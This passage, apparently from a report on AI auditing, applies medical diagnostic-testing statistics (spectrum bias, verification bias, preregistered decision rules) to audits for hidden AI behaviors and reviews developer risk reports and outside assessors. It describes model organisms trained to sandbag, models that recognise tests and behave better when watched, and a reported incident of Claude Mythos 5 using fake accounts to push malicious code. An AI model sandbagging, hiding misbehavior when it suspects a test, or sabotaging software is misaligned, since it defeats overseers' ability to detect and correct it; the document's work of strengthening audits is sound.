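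Richter and colleagues' test includes a tolerance, which lets the auditor ignore differences below a chosen size. An auditor could use a tolerance to test whether the target's rate is above nearly all clean models' rates, instead of just above their average. If clean models' true rates follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, 95% of them are below 29%. If the target's true rate is 33%, an e-process at the 1% level would take about 1,200 answers on average to show that the rate exceeds 29%, compared with 51 to show that it exceeds the clean average of 15.8%.

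The 29% limit depends on the assumed spread. If the standard deviation were 12 points, the limit would be about 36%, and a target at 33% would not be flagged. The auditor can only find out which limit is right by testing more controls. Testing the behavior directly may be quicker, because a model that gains 35 points from a single demonstration is suspicious regardless of how often clean models claim to sandbag.

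## Whether measured error rates hold for real models

When an audit team quotes a sensitivity of 80%, it usually means the audit caught 80% of a set of model organisms. Those organisms often show the behavior strongly and are built from small open models. A company about to release a model needs to know how often the audit would catch a behavior that nobody put there on purpose, and that rate could be much lower.

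### Obvious cases and healthy controls

In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why so many medical tests look excellent in the first published studies and then disappoint in clinics. One example was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker that doctors had hoped would reveal colon cancer. They concluded that early studies often test too narrow a range of people, whereas doctors need to test patients with early disease and patients with other illnesses that resemble it. The resulting error is now called spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that patients in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, while controls tend to be the "healthiest of the healthy", which hides false alarms.

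The same article cites Lijmer and colleagues' review of 184 studies, in which studies that recruited patients and controls separately overstated a test's diagnostic odds ratio about threefold. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. A screening test that flags 80% of bad models and 5% of clean ones has a ratio of 76. If the true ratio is a third of that, the test either catches 57% of bad models at the same false alarm rate, or still catches 80% but has a false alarm rate of 14%. If 1% of models are bad, the share of flags that are correct falls from 14% to 10% in the first case and 6% in the second.

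The bias doesn't always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pools studies of a test for bacterial DNA. Leaving out four studies that used controls not suspected of having the disease didn't materially change the results. But only five studies remained, and the 95% interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a fairly large bias could have gone unnoticed.

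Mild cases are a particular problem. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory test of police examiners who judge whether someone has taken drugs. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the examiners were worse at detecting the lower dose. Audit researchers could similarly train a behavior into model organisms at different strengths and report sensitivity at each strength.

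Auditors can't avoid separate recruitment altogether, because it is so far nearly the only design available for studying hidden behaviors in AI models. Hyde and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), describe a study of hearing screening in schools that had to draw its cases and controls from different populations because hearing loss was so rare. They note that this design is not recommended beyond the earliest evaluation of a test.

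How much the audit evidence weakens depends on which error rates change. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, use "spectrum effect" for any difference in sensitivity or specificity between groups of patients, and "spectrum bias" only for differences that also change the likelihood ratios. If an audit's sensitivity and false alarm rate both halve on real models, a flag is as informative as before, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence that a model is clean.

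The introspection adapter's results on Cedar and Oak could be misleading in this way. The adapter was trained on similar password-locked models, so these two may be unusually easy for it. Under the normal curves assumed earlier, flagging every model that scores above 27.5% catches 73% of sandbaggers. If real sandbaggers averaged 24.4%, only half as far above the controls' average, the same threshold would catch 36%. A score of 33% would still have a likelihood ratio of about 4, down from 6.8. But the likelihood ratio for an unflagged model would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, which is very weak evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

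### How the behavior was trained in

AuditBench gives the best measurement of a spectrum effect in audits, because the same 14 behaviors appear in models trained in four different ways. Averaged over tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned their behavior from documents and then received the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from demonstrations and then received the harsher training.

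The ranking of tools changes too. Scaffolded text completion found the behavior in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training and 82.6% with the harsher training. Much of this success comes from the match between the tool and the training, since both use raw text. Tools that inspect or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training, but made almost no difference on the corresponding demonstration-trained models. After the harsher training, they did worse on average than chat alone.

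Two methods in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compare a fine-tuned model with a reference model. SVD rank truncation takes the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights and keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. It did substantially better than earlier methods on document-trained models but stayed near the baseline on demonstration-trained ones. Adversarial decoding amplifies the differences between the two models' next-word predictions, which can expose words that the fine-tuned model favors but rarely produces. It performed about as well as SVD rank truncation, and it can also work without the base model by using a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

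*LoRAcles* trains language models to read the weights of a LoRA adapter and answer questions about what it has learned. The method achieved the best results so far on AuditBench, but it is prone to hallucination and currently reports only the most salient changes. According to the paper, this limits its use beyond narrow fine-tunes.

That limit matters because a company's release differs from its base model in many ways, so the largest change in the weights is more likely to reflect general helpfulness than a hidden loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, which may make their model organisms easier to audit than a model whose bad behavior emerged more diffusely.

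Real models may also be easier to audit. Most have not been trained to avoid confessing a particular behavior, and a developer can often inspect the training data. Jordan Taylor, first author of the sandbagging study, wrote in a personal comment that auditors can usually find hidden goals when someone has designed them into a model and the model is aware of them. But he suspects auditors are working in "easy-mode" today.

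A real model could resemble any of the AuditBench groups, so an auditor should calculate the result for both the highest and lowest sensitivity. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a particular behavior, and the investigator wrongly names that behavior in 5% of runs on clean models. One run that doesn't name it lowers the chance to 5.4% if sensitivity is 51.3%, but only to 8.3% if sensitivity is 22.2%. Averaging the two sensitivities would hide how little such a run lowers the chance in the harder case.

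### Misses that nobody looks for

Audit teams could in principle replace the organisms' error rates with rates from their own past audits. But they usually investigate only the models they flag, which produces verification bias. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes the same bias in hospitals, where doctors use earlier results to decide which patients to refer for the definitive test. This is good care, but it biases estimates of accuracy.

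In the earlier example of 10,000 models, the screening test flagged 80 of the 100 bad models and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. If the team investigates only those 575 flagged models, it will find 80 bad ones and could conclude that the test's sensitivity is 100%, because it never counts the 20 bad models the test missed.

The remedy is to also investigate a random sample of the unflagged models and scale up the number of misses found. Investigating a tenth of the 9,425 unflagged models would find two of the missed models on average, which implies 20 misses and the correct sensitivity of 80%. But this estimate is very imprecise. Finding two is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 53% to 97%, and 12% of such samples would contain no missed models. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps, as long as the team adjusts for the unequal sampling.

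Anthropic had this problem when it searched its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during a cybersecurity test. The company disclosed three incidents. While assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, it found a set that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The new search found all four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

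Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but that result is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. The incidents also came from tests built by one evaluation partner, so incidents elsewhere might look different. And Claude did not review the other 98% of transcripts, so it could not catch anything the first stage missed.

The UK AI Security Institute handled a similar limitation well when it used an automated monitor to count cheating on its tests. It estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found, and described the final counts as lower bounds. The estimated miss rate may still be too low, because cheating that people notice is probably also easier for a monitor to catch.

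### Models that recognize tests

An audit's error rates can also change if the model suspects it is being audited. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. Llama-based model organisms may do this much less often, so the sensitivity measured on them may not carry over to real models.

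A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more relevant figure from Anthropic's own audit. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed behavior, or by how much. The audit tool also produces false alarms, so the 43% needs a baseline like any other score.

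A model's ability to recognize tests could have a small or very large effect on a clean result. The table shows the effect for a model that would misbehave in 10% of situations if it never suspected a test, under the worst-case assumption that it never misbehaves when it recognizes one.

| Share of transcripts in which recognition stops the behavior | Misbehavior the auditor sees | Chance that 100 independent transcripts show none |
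|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | less than 0.01% |
| 43% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| 96% | 0.4% | 67% |

In the last row, a clean audit is almost no evidence that the model lacks a hidden behavior. More transcripts would help only slowly, and the auditor doesn't know which row applies.

Recognizing a test also distorts the baseline. If the controls rarely suspect a test and the target often does, the target can rank as the cleanest model while having the same tendencies as the rest. The target can also look worse than it is, because a deception detector may flag transcripts in which a model speculates about being tested. Controls therefore have to match the target in how often they suspect a test, as well as in the ways covered earlier. Comparisons with a developer's previous model are especially doubtful. In a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and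 newer Claude models behaved better when researchers replayed the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

Bad behavior remains informative even when the model suspects a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the same incident and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating undesired behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior from a model that suspects a test is much less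 informative than bad behavior.

More realistic tests reduce the problem. Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a test setup in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* whose transcripts none of the models they tried could reliably tell from real deployment data. That was in April 2026, and newer models may be able to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A sensitivity measured on last year's models can therefore be out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes.

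An auditor can measure how recognizing a test affects a model's behavior by running each scenario in a more realistic and a less realistic version, assigned at random, and comparing the rates of misbehavior. Comparing transcripts that mention a test with those that don't is less reliable, because the most extreme scenarios probably arouse the most suspicion. The experiment has to be large, because with 200 independent transcripts in each version, even a fall from 10% to 5% would be only 1.9 standard errors.

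### Real quirks and vague goals

An audit can also mislead by finding a real behavior that would never cause harm. Doctors call it overdiagnosis when a test correctly finds a disease that would never have harmed the patient. After ultrasound screening for thyroid cancer became common in South Korea, the rate of diagnosis in 2011 was about 15 times the rate in 1993, while deaths from the disease hardly changed. A biopsy could not have corrected this, because the patients did have cancer.

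An open-ended audit is prone to the same error, because almost any model has some odd behavior. If 1% of models have a dangerous behavior, 20% have a harmless quirk, and an investigator finds 80% of each, fewer than 5% of the findings are dangerous behaviors, even though every finding is accurate. Repeating the test on new prompts will confirm the harmless quirks too. The auditor must separately assess what harm the behavior could do and how often it would occur in use.

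Sheshadri and colleagues found several unplanned behaviors when they scanned 11,060 of their investigator's transcripts. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the target continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's reply too. Nearly all of the affected models had received the harsher training, and the researchers traced the fault to a bug that had put user messages in place of assistant answers in 11.2% of the training pairs. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the flagged share of the worst model's answers fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false positives. When the researchers tried to reproduce the other unplanned behaviors with about 17,000 new samples, each appeared in fewer than 1% of answers. An audit report that listed all of these behaviors together would have made the real defect hard to distinguish from those that appeared by chance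 in sampling.

Vague findings are harder to deal with. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer described giving every student in a class the same personality sketch, which each believed was written for them. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5. An auditor's report that a model "wants to be seen as helpful" is similar. It is true of most assistants, so it would be judged correct for a clean model almost as often as for a bad one. This can inflate a score, as with the benign imitator that claimed to maximize user engagement and so partly matched two AuditBench behaviors.

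The auditor can test whether a finding is too vague by giving a judge its description and shuffled, unlabeled transcripts from the target and 19 controls. If the judge finds that the description fits ten of the controls, the finding's likelihood ratio can't be much above 2, however well it fits the target. A description that fits only the target is worth following up.

### When nobody knows the truth

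All of these error rates depend on a reference standard, meaning whatever establishes the true answer. For a model organism, the standard is the training recipe and a check that the behavior appeared. This standard is incomplete because it covers only the implanted behavior. AuditBench counts a guess as correct only if it names that behavior, so an investigator that reported the bug in the training data would have been marked wrong. The organisms also keep the base model's own quirks, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Real models usually have no reference standard.

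Medical researchers sometimes use latent-class analysis in this situation. It treats the truth as an unobserved category and estimates it from the pattern of agreement between several imperfect tests. Let π be the prevalence, and let each tool i have a sensitivity sᵢ and a false alarm rate fᵢ. If the tools err independently given the truth, then

P(all three tools flag a model) = π × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃.

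Similar equations hold for the other seven patterns of flags. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so only seven are independent, which is just enough to estimate the seven unknowns. Two tools provide only three independent figures for five unknowns. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply them to two populations with different prevalences, since this gives six figures for six unknowns.

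The calculation needs no known answers, but it depends on assumptions that audits are likely to break. The most important is that the tools' errors are independent. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, none sandbags, but 100 overuse double negatives. Each of three tools flags 60% of those 100 and 5% of the rest, independently within each group. Latent-class analysis would give a prevalence of 10%, a sensitivity of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These figures would be wrong for sandbagging because they describe double negatives, even though the latent-class model would fit the data perfectly.

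Hui and Walter's version also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. An audit team might use organisms as the high-prevalence population and ordinary models as the other, but it would then be assuming that sensitivity on organisms carries over to real models, which is the point in doubt. Also, at a prevalence of 2%, a batch of 50 models contains one bad model on average, which is too few for any analysis to estimate sensitivity. Latent-class estimates can help check whether several tools' claimed error rates are compatible, but they can't replace known cases.

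### Hiding known cases among the real ones

Airport security and forensic laboratories measure errors during routine work. Airport X-ray machines can insert images of weapons into pictures of real passengers' bags and record whether the screener reacts. Some forensic laboratories submit made-up cases with known answers as if they were ordinary evidence. An audit team can similarly mix model organisms and known clean models into its ordinary audits, as suggested earlier for reviewers who may become too strict. The measured error rates then include the effects of tiredness, deadlines and misunderstandings between colleagues, which a benchmark leaves out.

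This works only if auditors can't tell the known cases from the real ones. A Llama model that calls itself PRISM-4 would be easy to spot among a company's own release candidates. The developer should therefore make both the model organisms and the benign fine-tunes from the model under audit, and someone outside the audit team should keep the list of known cases. Each case should go through the whole process, including the written verdict, because an auditor may notice evidence and still leave it out of the report. Before anyone acts on a verdict, the person keeping the list should reveal whether the model was a known case.

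The table shows how many known cases a team needs. It gives 95% Wilson intervals for a team that catches 80% of the organisms and flags 5% of the clean models.

| Known cases of each kind | Interval for sensitivity | Interval for false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58–92% | 1–24% |
| 40 | 65–89% | 1–17% |
| 100 | 71–87% | 2–11% |
| 200 | 74–85% | 3–9% |

About 40 model organisms are enough to distinguish a good audit from a poor one. For the false alarm rate, 100 clean models is a more sensible minimum, because the difference between a 2% rate and a 17% rate matters a great deal when most models are clean. The cases have to be independent, not repeated audits of the same few models.

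Few teams could reach these numbers quickly with whole models. If organisms make up one audit in 20 so that they stay rare, 40 organisms require 800 audits. Hiding known bad transcripts among the ones a reviewer reads is much faster. If the team hides two in each afternoon's batch of 40, the reviewer will have judged 40 bad transcripts after 20 afternoons. This measures only whether the reviewer recognizes bad behavior in a transcript, so the team must also estimate how often the audit produces a transcript that shows it. If the audit does so for 60% of organisms and the reviewer recognizes 90% of those transcripts, the overall sensitivity is 54%. Automated auditors can work through whole models much faster, so a team can test them with far more known cases.

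A flag on a supposedly clean model also needs investigation before it counts as a false alarm. The AuditBench researchers didn't know about the bug in their training data until they looked, and flagging a model trained on that data for writing the user's replies would have been correct.

Hidden model organisms can't remove spectrum bias, because they too were deliberately trained to have the behavior. A team can limit the bias by varying how the behavior was trained in and how strong it is, then reporting sensitivity for each kind and planning around the lowest. It should also keep models whose faults arose by accident. The AuditBench models from before the bug was fixed would make good test cases, because nobody designed their behavior to be found. Transcripts of real incidents, such as the four that Anthropic used to check its wider search, would also be good test cases, as long as the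 search's builders had not already tuned it to find them.

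## Writing the decision rule before the audit

An auditor who flags a model has to defend the flag to the developer whose release it delays, and one who clears a model may have to defend that decision after the model does harm. Either way, critics can argue that the auditor chose the standard of evidence to suit the result. The best protection is to write down the decision rule before seeing any results, state its error rates with their uncertainty, and describe the procedure well enough for another auditor to repeat it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also stresses repeatable tests, alongside evaluators' access and expertise.

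Medical trials suggest that writing a rule in advance can make a large difference. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did. Other things changed over those years, but some of the earlier successes probably came from choosing the outcome after seeing the data.

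### What to fix in advance

A written rule for an audit should cover the following:

- Hypotheses: the behaviors the audit tests for, such as deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities.
- Tools: the exact version of each tool, including any adapter or probe.
- Prompts: every question and system prompt, and the number of answers to collect for each.
- Judge: the judge model, its instructions, and how many answers a person will label to check it.
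- Score: how the labels become one number for each model.
- Controls: which models to use, and how many of them count as independent.
- Threshold: the score or rank that raises a flag, with an estimate of the false alarm rate and its upper limit.
- Combination rule: how to merge the results of several tools.
- Multiple tests: which tests belong together, and what error rate applies to the group.
- Confirming test: what test follows a flag, on what new data, and what result would fail to confirm it.
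- Unplanned findings: how to label anything the auditor discovers outside the plan.

Even one of these choices, if left open, can determine the verdict. If a target outscores all 56 AuditBench models, its p-value is 1.8% with all of them as controls but 6.7% with one model per behavior. With a 5% threshold, an auditor who picks between these control sets after the audit can choose whether to flag the model and reasonably defend either decision.

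Publishing the prompts before the audit would let a developer train the model to pass. The auditor can instead leave the file containing the rule with a third party, or publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. After the audit, the auditor releases the file so anyone can check that it hasn't changed. If a broken tool or an ambiguous prompt forces the auditor to depart from the plan, the report should give the date and reason for each change, along with the verdict under the original rule if the auditor can still work it out.

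Unplanned findings are often valuable, but nobody knows their false alarm rate. In the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, one benign model gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. The auditor looked for further clear examples of sabotage and could not substantiate any. Auditors should label a finding like this "exploratory" until a test on new data confirms it. However, if a transcript plainly shows serious misbehavior to two independent readers, acting immediately is justified.

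### Four verdicts, each with an action

A yes/no verdict gives the same answer for a model that barely misses the threshold and one that shows nothing unusual. It also gives a clean result the same weight whether the tool was good or could not have detected the behavior. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, the auditor gave a probability for each model and linked it to an action. For the three saboteurs, he wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". The benign models had red flags that auditors would have followed up in a real audit.

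Four verdicts are enough for most audits. The deadlines below are only examples.

| Verdict | Evidence | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | A low score from a tool that catches most models with the behavior | Release as planned | Audit again at the next version |
| Unresolved | A raised score with too few controls to judge it, or a low score from a tool of unknown sensitivity | Run the missing test | Two weeks, then restrict use as for a flag |
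| Flagged | A score above the threshold, with a measured false alarm rate | Restrict risky uses and run the confirming test | Four weeks, then delay the release until the test is done |
| Confirmed | A positive result on new data from a test that fails for different reasons | Delay the release and fix the model | Until a new version passes the audit |

The actions differ because evidence too weak for an expensive action can still justify a cheap one. Suppose that releasing a sandbagging model does as much harm as losing 1,000 days of an auditor's work. An action is then worth taking if

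chance of sandbagging × share of the harm prevented × 1,000 > cost of the action in days.

This is the cost-based threshold applied to each action separately. The costs and shares in the table are invented.

| Action | Cost in days | Share of the harm prevented | Worth taking if the chance of sandbagging is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the target and several benign models on one correct answer | 10 | 50% | 2% |
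| Restrict risky uses for a month | 15 | 30% | 5% |
| Delay the release for a month | 150 | 80% | 19% |

If 1% of models sandbag, a sandbagging-claim rate of 33% raises the chance that this model is sandbagging to about 6%, using the curves assumed earlier. That is high enough to justify the training test and the restriction, but not a delayed release, which would lose 150 days to prevent an average of 51 days of harm. If clean models vary more than assumed, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the chance is only 2.6% and only the training test is worthwhile.

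If the test is positive for 90% of sandbaggers and 10% of clean models, and errs independently of the adapter, a positive result raises the chance from 6% to 38%. A delay would then prevent an average of 306 days of harm for the same 150 days. A negative result lowers the chance to 0.8%, slightly less than before the audit. The company can then lift the restriction at once, whereas it couldn't recover a month of delay.

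One objection is that "unresolved" lets auditors avoid deciding. An auditor who wants to keep a developer's goodwill could mark every awkward result "unresolved", which would neither delay a release nor require the auditor to clear the model. The developer might be happy to leave those results unresolved.

The deadline is the main defense against this risk. In the scheme above, a developer that doesn't run the missing test within two weeks faces restrictions on its model. The restrictions give the developer a reason to finish the test, but a missed deadline is not evidence of sandbagging. The rule should allow at most one extension, and someone other than the auditor should approve it.

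The team should also count its unresolved verdicts on known cases. If it flags 60 of 100 model organisms, clears 10 and leaves 30 unresolved, its sensitivity is 86% without the unresolved cases but 60% with them. Reporting both figures stops a team from looking accurate by declining to judge the hard cases. Under a yes/no rule, the auditor would still have to flag or clear those cases, and readers could no longer tell which they were.

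### What medicine asks of a screening program

A program of audits may not be worthwhile even if the decision rule for each model is sound. In 1968, J. M. G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner drew up ten criteria for the World Health Organization to help countries decide which diseases to screen for. Audits for hidden behaviors meet about three of these criteria: the problem is important, the developers who volunteer for audits find the tests acceptable, and auditing continues with each major release.

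Audits partly meet three more of Wilson and Jungner's criteria. The first is a stage at which doctors can find the disease early, and the period before release is such a stage if the behavior is already present. The other two are an accepted treatment, and facilities for diagnosis and treatment. Developers can retrain a model or add safeguards, but retraining may hide a behavior without removing it. For example, retraining stopped AuditBench's models from disclosing behaviors they still had.

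The other four are mostly unmet: a suitable test, an understanding of how the condition develops, an agreed policy on whom to treat, and a reasonable balance of costs. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra notes that training may have taught the models to game them. She also says that companies don't usually make standardized claims about risk that outsiders could verify. Better tests will take years of research, but a company could adopt a policy this month on which models to treat, because it only has to write down its decision rule.

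Later revisions add requirements for the program as a whole. In 2008, Anne Andermann and colleagues collected criteria that others had proposed since 1968. These include defining the program's objectives and target population at the outset, planning its evaluation from the start, and having scientific evidence that it works. In 2018, Mark Dobrow and colleagues combined many such lists into 12 principles, several about how to run a program. The NHS-Galleri trial showed that accurate flags don't guarantee better outcomes. Nobody has run a comparable trial of whether audited models do less harm than unaudited ones.

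Medical journals use STARD, a 30-item checklist for reporting studies of a test's accuracy, which Patrick Bossuyt and colleagues published in 2003 and revised in 2015. Authors have to state whether they chose the cutoff in advance, whether the people reading the test knew the true answers, and how they handled unclear results. They also have to describe how severe the disease was, cross-tabulate the test results against the truth, give estimates with their uncertainty, and report the study's registration, protocol and funding. Audit researchers could adopt nearly all of these items unchanged, replacing the severity of the disease with the strength of the behavior.

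### Applying the rule to Cedar and Oak

Shenoy and colleagues were developing a tool, so they did not need to write a decision rule first. An auditor who wanted to use their result for a release decision would find these gaps.

| Part of the rule | What the researchers report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The models sandbag | Nothing |
| Tool | An adapter trained on seven categories, chosen partly for its results on these models | The six-category adapter's rates |
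| Prompts | Sample questions | The number of questions and answers |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4, labeling each answer yes or no | Its error rates against human labels |
| Score | Share of answers claiming any sandbagging: 33.0% | Separate rates for Cedar and Oak |
| Controls | Models with other implanted behaviors: 15.8% | Each control's rate, and any benign fine-tunes |
| Threshold | None | A cutoff, and how many controls exceed it |
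| Combination rule | None, with only one tool | How the adapter's errors correlate with those of other tools |
| Multiple tests | Two models and one behavior | A count of the adapters and scores tried |
| Confirming test | None | A direct test on the target and benign models |
| Unplanned findings | Some claims of general sandbagging, and reports of Oak's distracting behaviors | A rule for whether these count |

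This evidence supports a verdict of "unresolved" for both models. The 33.0% rate is about twice the controls' average, so the evidence doesn't support "no signal". But without the controls' individual rates, it's unclear how often a clean model would score that high. Shenoy and colleagues also say that possible confounds prevent a definite conclusion. They chose a permissive score because any sign of sandbagging in a realistic audit would warrant further investigation.

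The red team's passwords show that Cedar and Oak sandbag, but that doesn't make "unresolved" the wrong verdict. An auditor in the field would not have the passwords, and an unusual clean model could produce the same evidence.

The separate rates for Cedar, Oak and each control are the first missing figures to get, because the researchers could calculate them without new experiments. If one of the two models ranked in the middle of the controls, the adapter would provide no evidence against it. If both outscored every control, the verdict would still depend on how many independent models the 56 controls represent.

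The next step is to test directly by training on correct demonstrations. If benign fine-tunes of the same Llama model gained much less than Oak's 35 points, that result alone would justify flagging Oak, and repeating the test on new challenges could confirm it. The same comparison would settle Cedar's case. Until then, an evaluator should not treat either model's low scores as proof that it lacks a dangerous capability.

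### How developers turn audits into ratings

Developers publish audit results in system cards, which accompany a model's release, and in broader risk reports. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used its alignment audit to support one of several claims in an argument about sabotage. Another claim concerned what to expect based on earlier models and training incentives. Anthropic gives the final rating in words, and in a report from early 2026 it called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". By April, it still called the risk very low, but higher than before.

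In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to an article on Webull, the company thought its arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more conservative rating because it was uncertain. That caution was sensible, but without a rule written in advance, an outsider can't tell how much more evidence would have raised the rating to "moderate", or what Anthropic would then have done differently.

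The August report also relies on an absence of evidence. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to hide misbehavior from its oversight, so not having seen severe misbehavior is evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how sensitive the oversight is. The report acknowledges that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, so not having seen it should count for less.

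A yes/no threshold can hide uncertainty, as a dispute over another part of the same report shows. Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of its research progress, and told the public that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain, with a central estimate just below 2 and an acknowledgment that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but concludes that the models may already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have described this evidence more accurately as "unresolved" than as "not yet".

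Some ratings also rest on little data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns Anthropic's February judgment about automated research, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff because most of the company's tests had become too easy to be informative. A survey can be part of a sound rule, but before anyone responds, the company should fix the questions, the respondents and the number of yes answers that would change the rating.

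### What outside assessors can see and publish

Outside assessors could check whether a company followed its rule if they have enough access and can publish what they find. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But assessors have not always been free to publish. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish the results. Anthropic had a similar veto over an October review of its misalignment rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions, but they worked only from the company's report and could not check the evidence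 behind it.

The terms for independent evaluators improved that month, when Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access like that of employees. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that the company can't veto their findings. METR, a nonprofit, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments.

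Anthropic can redact confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. The assessors could publish their main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. The nonprofit Transluce gives its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and review selected alignment tests. OpenAI decides on any further access and can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results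 about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce will also report which requests OpenAI refused and document its working conditions under the published standard AEF-1, which partly overlaps with STARD.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assessment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms, which allow OpenAI to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but objects that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. Other safety researchers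 made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Publishing a decision rule beforehand would make redacted assessments easier to trust. Readers would know which tests the assessors had planned and what result would have counted against the company, even if they never saw the data. Apollo has already named four claims to assess, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. If Apollo also stated what evidence would refute each claim, it would have most of a decision rule.

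The rule's deadlines also have to fit the publication terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit. But if the company can release the model during that period, the public may learn of an unresolved verdict only after the release. The restrictions that come with a verdict should therefore start when the assessor reports it to the company.

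### Illinois's audit requirement

These arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier AI developers to have an independent audit every year.

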